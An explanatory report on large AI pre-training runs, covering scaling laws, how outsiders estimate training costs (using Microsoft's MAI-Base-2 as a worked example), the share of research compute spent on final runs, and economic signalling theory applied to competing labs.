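# Large pre-training runs and infrastructure scale in the competition among frontier AI labs

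## What a large pre-training run is and who undertakes one

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage in making a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In a large pre-training run, a developer uses thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months to adjust one model until it predicts the next piece of text well, training it on trillions of pieces. Few companies do this at the largest scale. Outsiders watch their runs closely, because a company that keeps paying for bigger ones presumably intends to stay among the frontier labs, the developers whose best models are among the most capable in the world. In December 2026 the strongest models available to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

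### Predicting the next token

Most frontier labs reveal little about how they build their models. A useful exception is *MAI-Thinking-1*, a long technical report from June 2026 in which Microsoft's in-house lab, Microsoft AI, describes how it built one model, from raw data to finished product.

Models process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Microsoft's vocabulary has 200,019 distinct tokens. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* equates 256,000 tokens with a 600-page document. At that rate, the 30 trillion tokens of the main pre-training run would fill about 70 billion pages.

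The model is a very long list of parameters, numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next from the text so far. They start out random, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the loop that improves them. The model works through a stretch of text, assigning a probability to each possible next token. A formula scores these probabilities against the token that actually came next. The training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real text more likely, and moves on to more text.

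The score is the loss, or prediction error, which engineers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A lower score is better: a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, while one that gave each a probability of one tenth would score 2.30. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), claims in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from pre-training.

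In the simplest design, a model uses every parameter to process every token. Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits part of the network into many blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Microsoft's base model, MAI-Base-1, has 512 experts in each such layer and uses 8 per token. It has 962 billion parameters in total, but only 34.7 billion are active for any one token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, but the active count is more useful, because it determines most of the arithmetic and therefore most of the training cost. Headlines about a "trillion-parameter model" give only the total.

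A developer pays for the arithmetic in a pre-training run, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The operations run on accelerators, which are chips built for neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Even a run well short of the frontier can take about 10^23 FLOP (a one followed by 23 zeros). Marin, a ten-person project that trains models in the open, used that many on a model with 16 billion active parameters, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

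### From base model to product

Pre-training produces a base model. It has broad knowledge and can plausibly continue almost any text, but it has not yet learned how to behave towards a user or work through a long task.

Microsoft then mid-trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, chosen to prepare it for reasoning and coding. The mixture was 55% code, 35% science and mathematics and 10% general material, according to a Chinese blogger's notes on the report, *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*. During this stage, Microsoft also increased the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000.

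Everything after that is post-training. Its main tool is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or people grade the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades. Microsoft made three specialist models this way, one for scientific reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them by distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of others. *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a DeepLearning.AI summary, reports that the post-training data included more than 5 million science and mathematics questions and more than 160,000 coding questions.

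So one base model can serve several products, and developers can also build new models from versions already tuned for a product. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) describes how a model tuned for the Copilot programming assistant became the starting point for one that works in spreadsheets. This reuse is a large part of the economic case for an expensive run, since it spreads the run's cost across several products.

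Until about September 2024, most language models took around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Then new reinforcement learning methods produced "reasoning" models, and extra post-training became a more efficient way to improve models than extra pre-training. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that these methods let a lab reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. It concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. For a while, then, a lab could advance the frontier without a larger pre-training run, and the size of OpenAI's latest run alone would have been a misleading measure of its position.

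### Why a lab can plan a run

A lab can plan an expensive run because prediction error falls in a regular way as training grows. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the error followed smooth curves as model size, data and compute increased. A scaling law is usually written L = E + A × C^(−α), where L is the prediction error, or loss, C is the compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants fitted to measurements. The exponent α is small, so returns diminish. If it were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 21%, and the next tenfold increase would cut only another 16% of the original amount. The pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recounts, but its cause is still in dispute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)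 treats it as a local empirical rule whose slope can change from one setting to another.

In practice, a lab fits the curve itself using a series of smaller runs of increasing size, called a scaling ladder. Microsoft's ladder has eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The lab holds the number of training tokens per active parameter constant within each experiment, so that only scale varies. It tests every proposed change this way, because improvements that look good in small models often shrink in larger ones. The lab also uses the curve to measure each change's efficiency gain, which is 1.3 if the old recipe would need 30% more compute to match the new one's loss.

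These forecasts can be very accurate. Marin published its expected loss for the model with 16 billion active parameters beforehand, and the actual loss was within 1% of it. Hall describes the project's current run, which is training a model with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, as almost boring because the loss was tracking its forecast two weeks in.

The curve forecasts loss, though, and nobody has a comparable formula for which skills a model will have at a given loss. A lab can know quite precisely how well its next base model will predict text and still have to guess how much customers will pay for it.

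OpenAI's gains from pre-training have been uneven. In November 2026 it published the loss of 13 of its base models, measured on the same held-out sample of its internal code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these losses, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss, so OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from post-training. That fits Epoch AI's account of GPT-5.

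The recent drop in loss doesn't contradict diminishing returns to compute, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Better data or a better training recipe would also lower the loss, and Raschka asks for the same chart plotted against FLOP. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely, but warns that scores are hard to compare between labs because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. The series is therefore more useful for comparing OpenAI's models with its earlier ones than with competitors' models.

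### What sets a large run apart from other research

A final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training behind a released model, accounts for only part of a lab's research spending. Experiments, abandoned models and synthetic data also use compute, and Epoch AI thinks the total compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-5 probably rose even as the final run shrank. Most of this other spending can be split into smaller pieces, so a lab can stop one experiment, learn from it and start another on the same chips the next day.

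A large pre-training run can't be split up like that, because all its chips work on the same model and must keep exchanging results. According to *MAI-1*, an online reference page, the 8,192 Nvidia chips used for MAI-Base-1 share a single high-speed network. In October, Microsoft AI (2026) announced a successor, MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 80 billion active ones. Pre-training it occupied 16,000 chips for 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. That is about 14.6 million chip-hours that weren't available for customers or other experiments. Marin planned about three months for its current run.

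Fixing a run midway is hard, and Microsoft named its training system YOLO, for "You Only Launch Once". Marin's team launched its earlier 32-billion-parameter model without much testing, on spare chips that the owner could reclaim at any moment, and the loss began to spike. The project's one full-time employee changed the model's internal design partway through and eventually moved the job to a stable block of chips, and the model came out rather well. But such a rescue takes up time on every chip in the cluster, and a ladder of smaller test runs would have exposed some of the trouble using a small fraction of the chip time.

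Choices made before launch affect every product built on the model. For instance, Microsoft's training data includes no web pages from after September 2025, so any product that shares the base model starts with that gap in its knowledge. Microsoft also deliberately trained MAI-Base-1 on about 860 tokens per active parameter, several times the 100 to 200 it uses when testing designs, to get a more compact model that would be cheap to run for many users. If it had misjudged what its customers wanted, post-training could have fixed only some of the problems, and changing the model's size or design would have required another run.

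### Owners and renters

The companies that undertake the largest runs either own their chips or rent them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division, which makes the Grok models, own large data centres and train in them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies, often under contracts that commit them years ahead. Much smaller teams can rent too. Marin, for example, uses chips from the cloud company CoreWeave, with a grant from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive.

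Owning data centres is weak evidence of ambition in model-building, because the owner can sell the capacity instead. Microsoft is the clearest case. It had plenty of infrastructure but relied on OpenAI for its best models. In August 2025, Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* reported that Microsoft had trained its first large in-house model on about 15,000 chips, when the makers of Grok were using more than 100,000. Microsoft's later runs are a real change of course, although it still competes largely on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

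A lab that rents its compute has less to fall back on if its models disappoint, and the company it rents from may also be its rival. OpenAI is one of Microsoft's largest customers and partners, and Microsoft owns a stake in it. In October 2026, the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that MAI-Base-2 predicted text better than the base model behind GPT-5.6, codenamed "Spud", and had needed a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relays Business Insider's reporting, adds that he hinted at privileged knowledge of how OpenAI's models perform, which few labs would want a competitor to have.

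### What an assessor has to find out

Someone judging a lab's position from its runs has to answer a chain of questions, each of which leans on the ones before it:

- What did the run cost, and how uncertain is the estimate?
- Would a lab with less skill or less resolve have paid for it too?
- How far can outsiders trust a report that a run succeeded, or that it failed?
- Does the lab need its own base model at all, when it could build on someone else's?
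- How much compute does it command, owned and rented together?
- How much of its cluster's time goes into training progress that it keeps?
- Where does its training data come from, and could a rival get the same?
- Do custom chips make its compute cheaper than Nvidia's would?
- If scale does give it a lead, how long before competitors close the gap?

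## Estimating what a pre-training run costs

Frontier labs almost never publish what a run cost, and they now publish fewer of the facts that would let outsiders work it out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models. Nearly all cost figures are therefore estimates. Estimators first work out how much computation the run took, then price it. Pricing causes more confusion, because the same run can validly be priced at $25 million, $50 million or $600 million depending on what the estimator counts.

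### Counting the computation

If a lab discloses the size of its model and the amount of training text, one multiplication gives the FLOP:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six in the formula is the number of FLOP that training takes per active parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, using each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass calculates how to adjust every parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. For Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, using total parameters instead of active ones would overstate the computation by a factor of 28.

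The formula gives a slightly low estimate because it leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. The size of the omitted part depends on the model's design. In MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI limited five of every six attention layers to a window of 512 tokens, which keeps the omitted part small.

The other approach is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, which requires no knowledge of the model. Epoch AI did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. It used satellite images of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and a third-party estimate to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that renting the chips cost $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million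 chip-hours and $390 million. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

When neither approach works, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. This is the weakest method, and it has become weaker since 2024 because reasoning-focused post-training can raise scores without more pre-training.

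### From FLOP to dollars

An estimator who starts from FLOP needs a further step to reach a price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, set out the formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip can theoretically do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that training achieves. Multiplying the two by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the useful FLOP from one chip-hour. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chip-hours. For the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. They assume utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

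Suppose a run took 10^24 FLOP on those chips. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, it needed 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. At 35% and $1.50 the cost falls to $1.2 million, and at 15% and $3 it rises to $5.6 million. An estimator who knows the exact FLOP can therefore still be off by about a factor of two in either direction.

A chip's peak speed is higher when it stores each number in fewer bits. The H800's peak is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, so using the wrong one shifts the estimate by about half. The utilisation figure must also be measured against the same peak. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 partly in 8-bit numbers but measured its utilisation, about 20%, against the 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 per GPU, so an estimate that uses the 20% should also use the 16-bit peak.

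The model's main pre-training run processed 30 trillion tokens, which required about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.5 million GPU-hours at 20% utilisation. On 8,192 GPUs, that would take about 18 days without interruptions. At $2.50 to $4 per GPU-hour, it would cost between $9 million and $14 million.

### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 as a worked example

The successor has 80 billion active parameters and trained for 38 days on 16,000 chips, which Le Monde Informatique identifies as Nvidia GB200 GPUs. It reportedly trained on 50 trillion tokens of text. With these figures, an estimator can use both approaches and check one against the other.

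The cost estimate depends on whether "GB200" means one GPU or two. Nvidia uses the name for a module with two GPUs and a processor, so 16,000 GB200s could mean 32,000 GPUs and twice the cost. Microsoft seems to mean a single GPU. Its report on MAI-Base-1 gives the peak speed "per GB200 GPU", and a Microsoft engineering post lists 8,192 GPUs in 128 racks, or 64 per rack. A full rack holds 72 GPUs on 36 modules, so 64 can't be a count of modules.

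The token count is the least certain input, but it is plausible. Fifty trillion tokens over 80 billion active parameters is 625 tokens per parameter, within the 500 to 1,000 that Microsoft AI gives as typical for its main runs.

The chip count gives 14.6 million GPU-hours. Large customers negotiate GB200 prices privately, so any hourly rate is an assumption. At $2.50 to $4 per GPU-hour, somewhat above what Epoch AI assumes for the older H800, the run cost about $36 million to $58 million. The other approach estimates the run's compute at 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

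The two results are consistent if the utilisation they imply is realistic. At peak speed, the cluster could have done about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in 38 days, so the run achieved about 18% of the peak, close to the 20% Microsoft measured on MAI-Base-1. If the 16,000 had been two-GPU modules, utilisation would have been only 9%, which is another reason to read the number as single GPUs.

The estimate fits less well with Microsoft's statement that it raised the utilisation of the model's mixture-of-experts layers from 24% to 35%, since one would then expect higher overall utilisation than in the old run. Interruptions may have taken up some of the 38 days, which would lower an average over the whole period but not a measurement taken while the chips were working. The FLOP formula also leaves out some of the work, and the token count may be too low. At 30% utilisation throughout, the same GPUs would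 have done 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. These uncertainties don't affect the price, which depends only on the hours.

The cost of a start-up's run gives a rough check on the hourly rate. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a run on GB200s that cost about $4 million and took about five times the pre-training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so at Magic's cost per FLOP, MAI-Base-2 would have cost about $61 million, just above the top of the range. This only shows that the range is about right, because Magic's numbers are round and its utilisation may differ from Microsoft's.

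The Microsoft estimate also allows a rough guess at what OpenAI paid. If Suleyman's "quarter of the compute" remark, relayed by 凤凰网, is literally true, OpenAI's run used around 10^26 FLOP and cost $150 million to $230 million at the same utilisation and prices. This guess is less reliable than the Microsoft estimate because Suleyman was praising his own team and gave no FLOP count for either model.

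### Rent, depreciation or purchase

All the prices so far are based on renting chips by the hour. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares this rental basis with two others. The amortised basis counts only the value the chips lost during training, plus electricity. The purchase basis counts the full price of the cluster.

For the amortised basis, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips get better per dollar, which they measured at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip bought for $100 is worth about $72 a year later. Their approximation for the hardware cost of a run is:

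Amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last two factors multiply to 0.32, the fraction of its value that a chip would lose in a year if it kept depreciating at the starting rate.

Applying this to MAI-Base-2 requires a price per GPU. Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that Colossus, the supercomputer that trains the Grok models, used over $7 billion of hardware. Mezha's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million* put the cluster at more than 200,000 GPUs, so each cost about $35,000. This figure is crude because Colossus mixes older H100s with GB200s. At that price, the GPUs lost about $19 million of value over the run's 14.6 million GPU-hours. Chips have improved faster lately. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the gain in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, which would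 raise the depreciation to about $23 million.

Electricity adds little to the cost of a run. In its estimate for the model Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 draws up to 700 watts, then multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. It took the average draw as three quarters of the maximum, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, MAI-Base-2 would have used about 19 gigawatt-hours, though its GB200 GPUs draw more than H100s. At 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would have cost $1.5 million to $3.7 million.

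Buying the 16,000 GPUs in the MAI-Base-2 cluster at $35,000 each would cost $560 million, not including the building and power supply. To include those, we can use Epoch AI's estimate that a data centre of about 1.1 gigawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic cost $35 billion, or $32 million per megawatt. The MAI-Base-2 cluster would need at least 27 megawatts, even if its GPUs drew only as much power as H100s, so at that rate it would cost about $870 million or more.

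| Basis | What it counts | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | GPU-hours at $2.50–4 each | $36–58 million |
| Amortised | Value the chips lost, plus electricity | $20–27 million |
| Purchase | The whole cluster, without or with its building | $560–870 million |

Cottier and colleagues found a matching pattern across dozens of models. Their rental estimates were on average about twice their amortised ones, and buying the hardware cost 10 to 100 times the amortised estimate. For GPT-4, they estimated $40 million amortised and $800 million to buy the hardware.

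The rental basis suits a lab that rents its chips, using the contract price if it is known. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised basis for developers that own their chips, because cloud prices include the provider's margin. The choice is less clear for Microsoft, which owns its chips but also sells cloud computing, so the rent it could have charged customers is a fair measure of what it gave up for the run. The purchase price helps show how much money a newcomer would have to raise before training anything, and how much an investor could lose if the models fail and nobody else wants the chips.

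### The forecast of a billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues estimated how fast training costs were growing, using 41 models from a database of 796 notable AI models. Each was released by the end of 2023 and was among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. They priced the hardware using 142 historical purchase and rental prices. The amortised cost of a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Rental prices gave a factor of 2.5. Without models trained on Google's TPUs, which Google did not sell and whose cost the team had to estimate, the factor was about 3.

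On average, accelerators accounted for 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers for 29% and the network linking them for 17%. The team also estimated the total development cost, including experiments and staff, of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of this cost, research staff (including their equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%.

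"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The forecast starts from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and assumes that costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that a single run would cost nearly $1 billion in 2024. The forecast date is close, and no public estimate has reached $1 billion.

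The highest estimate for a single run is Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI calculated it in two ways, by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2 and by adding up depreciation and power, and both gave the same median. The estimate was well above the roughly $310 million implied at the time by the trend of costs growing 2.4 times a year. But the record has hardly risen since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracked Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and put the most expensive known run at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about $400 million in 2023 dollars. By then the trend implied about $740 million.

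The Grok 4 estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI based its chip-hour figure on vague public statements by the developer, which was then named xAI. That figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because together they imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, far above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume. Training in 8-bit numbers could explain part of the gap. But if the FLOP count is right and utilisation was 35%, the run took about 400 million chip-hours and cost around $800 million.

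Secrecy is a likely reason why the public record has stalled. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* now estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 study found. At that pace, the cost of a successor to Grok 4 would have passed $1 billion in early 2026. But the largest runs don't grow every year, as GPT-5 probably showed. Still, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and a billion-dollar run would be about a tenth of that. A lab has probably already paid for one, or soon will, but nobody outside the labs can confirm it.

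### One run in the research budget

Denain and Wu estimated how much of a lab's research compute goes into final training runs. They added estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. Both Chinese companies had disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
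|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

To get the shares, Denain and Wu used the formula above to price the models each company released during a window that started one quarter after the spending did, since a lab pays for a model some months before it comes out. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a different utilisation, hourly price and, for models with poor disclosure, FLOP count. Within each draw they applied one utilisation and one price to every model, so an error in either moves all the costs in the same direction and doesn't average out.

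The uncertainty is large and most visible for MiniMax. Hailuo 02, a video model, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the MiniMax share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 22.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether MiniMax works differently from the other two. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and the choice affects the estimated cost of any model with heavy post-training.

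The totals used to calculate these shares also have problems. Z.ai reports only its fees to outside computing suppliers, although it also owns some equipment, so its true share is probably below 12.3%. OpenAI's $5 billion total is based on press reports about documents it showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. It includes $3 billion for training compute and $2 billion for research compute. The reported research figure was $1 billion, but OpenAI had spread that cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the figure.

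The shares are also shares of spending. A final run's share of the FLOP would be higher, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting make experiments use chips less efficiently than a big run does.

Even with these caveats, the finding that final runs are a minority of research compute looks solid. The estimated share was below a quarter at all three companies, which differ greatly in size and span two countries, and the estimates would have to be several times too low to overturn the finding. If Microsoft AI divided its spending similarly, it would have spent between $160 million and $600 million on research compute in a year when MAI-Base-2 was its only big run.

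### Where published figures go wrong

In December 2024 the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which it priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but in the best-known misreading of a training cost, many people took it as the cost of building a model close to the frontier. In January 2025, alarm about cheap Chinese AI helped cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in a day.

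The $5.6 million figure holds up as the cost of the training run. DeepSeek trained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported hours, that is about 22% of the H800's 8-bit peak, an ordinary utilisation for a model trained largely in 8-bit numbers. But it was a mistake to treat that run as the whole cost. If the shares Denain and Wu found at other companies applied to DeepSeek, it would also have spent about $25 million to $58 million on research compute, though DeepSeek may not resemble those companies.

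Mixing accounting bases causes even larger errors. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is a rental cost, and comparing it with the $800 million it cost to buy GPT-4's hardware makes DeepSeek look over 140 times cheaper. If GPT-4's rental cost was about twice its amortised cost, the average ratio Cottier and colleagues found, it was roughly $80 million, and the gap shrinks to about 14 times. The remaining gap is partly due to GPT-4's older chips, which did less arithmetic per dollar.

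Estimates also tend to leave out the runs before the successful one. Microsoft went through five major generations of MAI-Base-1 before settling on the final design, and moved its training tests from 4,096 GPUs to 8,192 along the way. Cottier and colleagues tried to account for such work by assuming that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The OpenAI figures imply a multiplier of about ten, though they cover all of the company's research, not just the work behind the released models. An outsider estimating the full cost of a model should probably use a multiplier well above two and say what it includes.

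Staff costs are harder to estimate because researchers divide their time between several projects. Cottier and colleagues assumed that most contributors spent between 5% and 80% of their time on the model and that a typical one cost $330,000 a year, including shares. On those assumptions, staff cost tens of millions of dollars each for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, about as much as the accelerators did. The GPU-hour estimate for MAI-Base-2 above excludes staff costs and all the post-training that turns the base model into a product Microsoft can sell.

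## Deciding when a run is a credible signal

A run might show that a lab intends to stay at the frontier, that it can raise a lot of money, or that it is good at training models. Knowing what the run cost doesn't settle which of these it shows, because a lab can have one without the others. Microsoft had the money and chips for a large run well before it tried to build top models of its own. Marin has trained models skilfully with ten people and a grant, but it could not pay for a frontier run.

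Labs seldom describe their runs as signals, so treating a run as one is partly an outsider's inference. Economists have worked out when that inference is safe, and their conditions don't require the lab to intend a signal.

### When a run separates strong labs from weak ones

The theory began with job applicants. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) imagined an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some applicants would produce 2 for the employer and others 1. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. If the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, the less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't study. The more productive ones spend only 0.75 to earn the same extra 1, so they do. The employer is then right to expect more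 from educated applicants, even if the education taught them nothing.

Economists call education of this kind a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it isn't worthwhile for those who lack that quality. The cost must differ between the two groups, because otherwise both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that an applicant "need not think of himself as signaling", and a lab that only wants a better model can likewise send a signal without intending to.

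Labs pay much the same price to rent chips, so a training run can distinguish strong labs from weak ones only if their chances of success differ. Suppose a run costs 100 and a successful one earns 200. A strong lab that succeeds 80% of the time expects to earn 160, a profit of 60. A weak lab that succeeds 20% of the time expects to earn 40, a loss of 60. A run breaks even at a 50% chance of success, so only the strong lab starts one, and an outsider who sees a run can conclude that the lab is strong.

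With the same numbers, a run can also show that a lab intends to stay in the competition. If half of the 200 arrives a year later, through the products a lab builds on the model, then a strong lab that plans to quit before then expects only 80 and loses 20, so it won't run either. Capital is the easiest of the three things to establish, because any lab that runs has shown that it could find 100 up front.

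All this depends on who pays and when the reward arrives:

| Arrangement | Strong lab | Weak lab | Who runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab pays 100 and earns 200 on success | +60 | −60 | Strong only |
| Lab pays 100 and earns 200 on announcement | +100 | +100 | Both |
| Investors bear 70, lab keeps the whole reward | +130 | +10 | Both |
| Investors bear 70 and take 70% of the reward | +18 | −18 | Strong only |

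If the reward comes on announcement, perhaps as a higher share price or a new funding round, the chance of success stops mattering and both labs announce. Even if only 75 arrives on announcement and the other 125 on success, the weak lab breaks even. And if nobody checks whether the run took place, a lab can announce one and keep the 100. *Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* (2025) reaches a related result in a model of an established firm that invests to impress later rivals. When rivals see a record of the investment more often, less capable firms imitate it more, and it reveals less about capability. The paper is about firms in general, but labs that publicise every run would face the same problem.

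Outside money is a subtler problem. When investors bear 70 of the cost and the lab keeps the whole reward, the weak lab risks only 30 to earn an expected 40, so it runs too. The last row of the table shows that this depends on the terms of the deal. If the investors share the reward in proportion to their money, the weak lab expects to lose 18 and stays out. An assessor therefore has to find out how much of the loss would fall on the people who decided to launch the run.

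Investors would not knowingly accept the generous terms unless they gained in some other way, and some do. In its 2026 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned about chipmakers and large cloud companies that take stakes in AI labs, which then commit to buying chips or computing from them. According to Quartz (2026), the bank also complained that the terms of these deals are often poorly disclosed. An investor who is also the supplier gets part of the money back as sales, even if the model fails. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a polemical paper, is too sweeping when it calls a lab's headline valuation "less a market signal than a coordinated price", since many investors in labs sell them nothing. But a funding round led by a lab's supplier is weaker evidence of the lab's quality than one led by a fund with nothing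 to sell.

When both strong and weak labs do large runs, the results still help distinguish them. Suppose half of all labs are strong and every lab does a run. Knowing that a lab has done a run then tells us nothing about its strength, but one success raises the chance that it is strong from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94%. A record of finished models is therefore better evidence of skill than any amount of spending.

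For a run to be a credible signal, the lab must also know whether it is strong. A run reveals only what the lab believes, so a weak lab that wrongly puts its chances at 80% will go ahead with the run as confidently as a strong one. A scaling ladder reduces this risk, but it forecasts only the model's loss, and success in the example also depends on what customers will pay.

### Sunk costs and commitment

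Spence's applicants reveal traits they already have. A firm can also spend money to change what it will want to do later, and so change what others expect it to do. This is called commitment, a step that is expensive to reverse. If a firm has left itself no way to back out, others don't need to trust its word. The idea goes back to Thomas Schelling. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Ferrara, summarizes his 1960 contribution as the point that a costly threat can be credible.

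Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, applied this to factories. An established firm can keep newcomers out by building enough capacity to make their entry unprofitable, though some of it may sit idle as long as nobody enters. This works partly because the investment is irreversible. Dixit (1979, published as an article in 1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, asked what the established firm would do once a newcomer had arrived. According to *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, Spence's idle capacity relied on a threat to flood the market that the firm would not want to carry out. Flooding the market would hurt the firm itself, so a sensible newcomer would ignore the threat.

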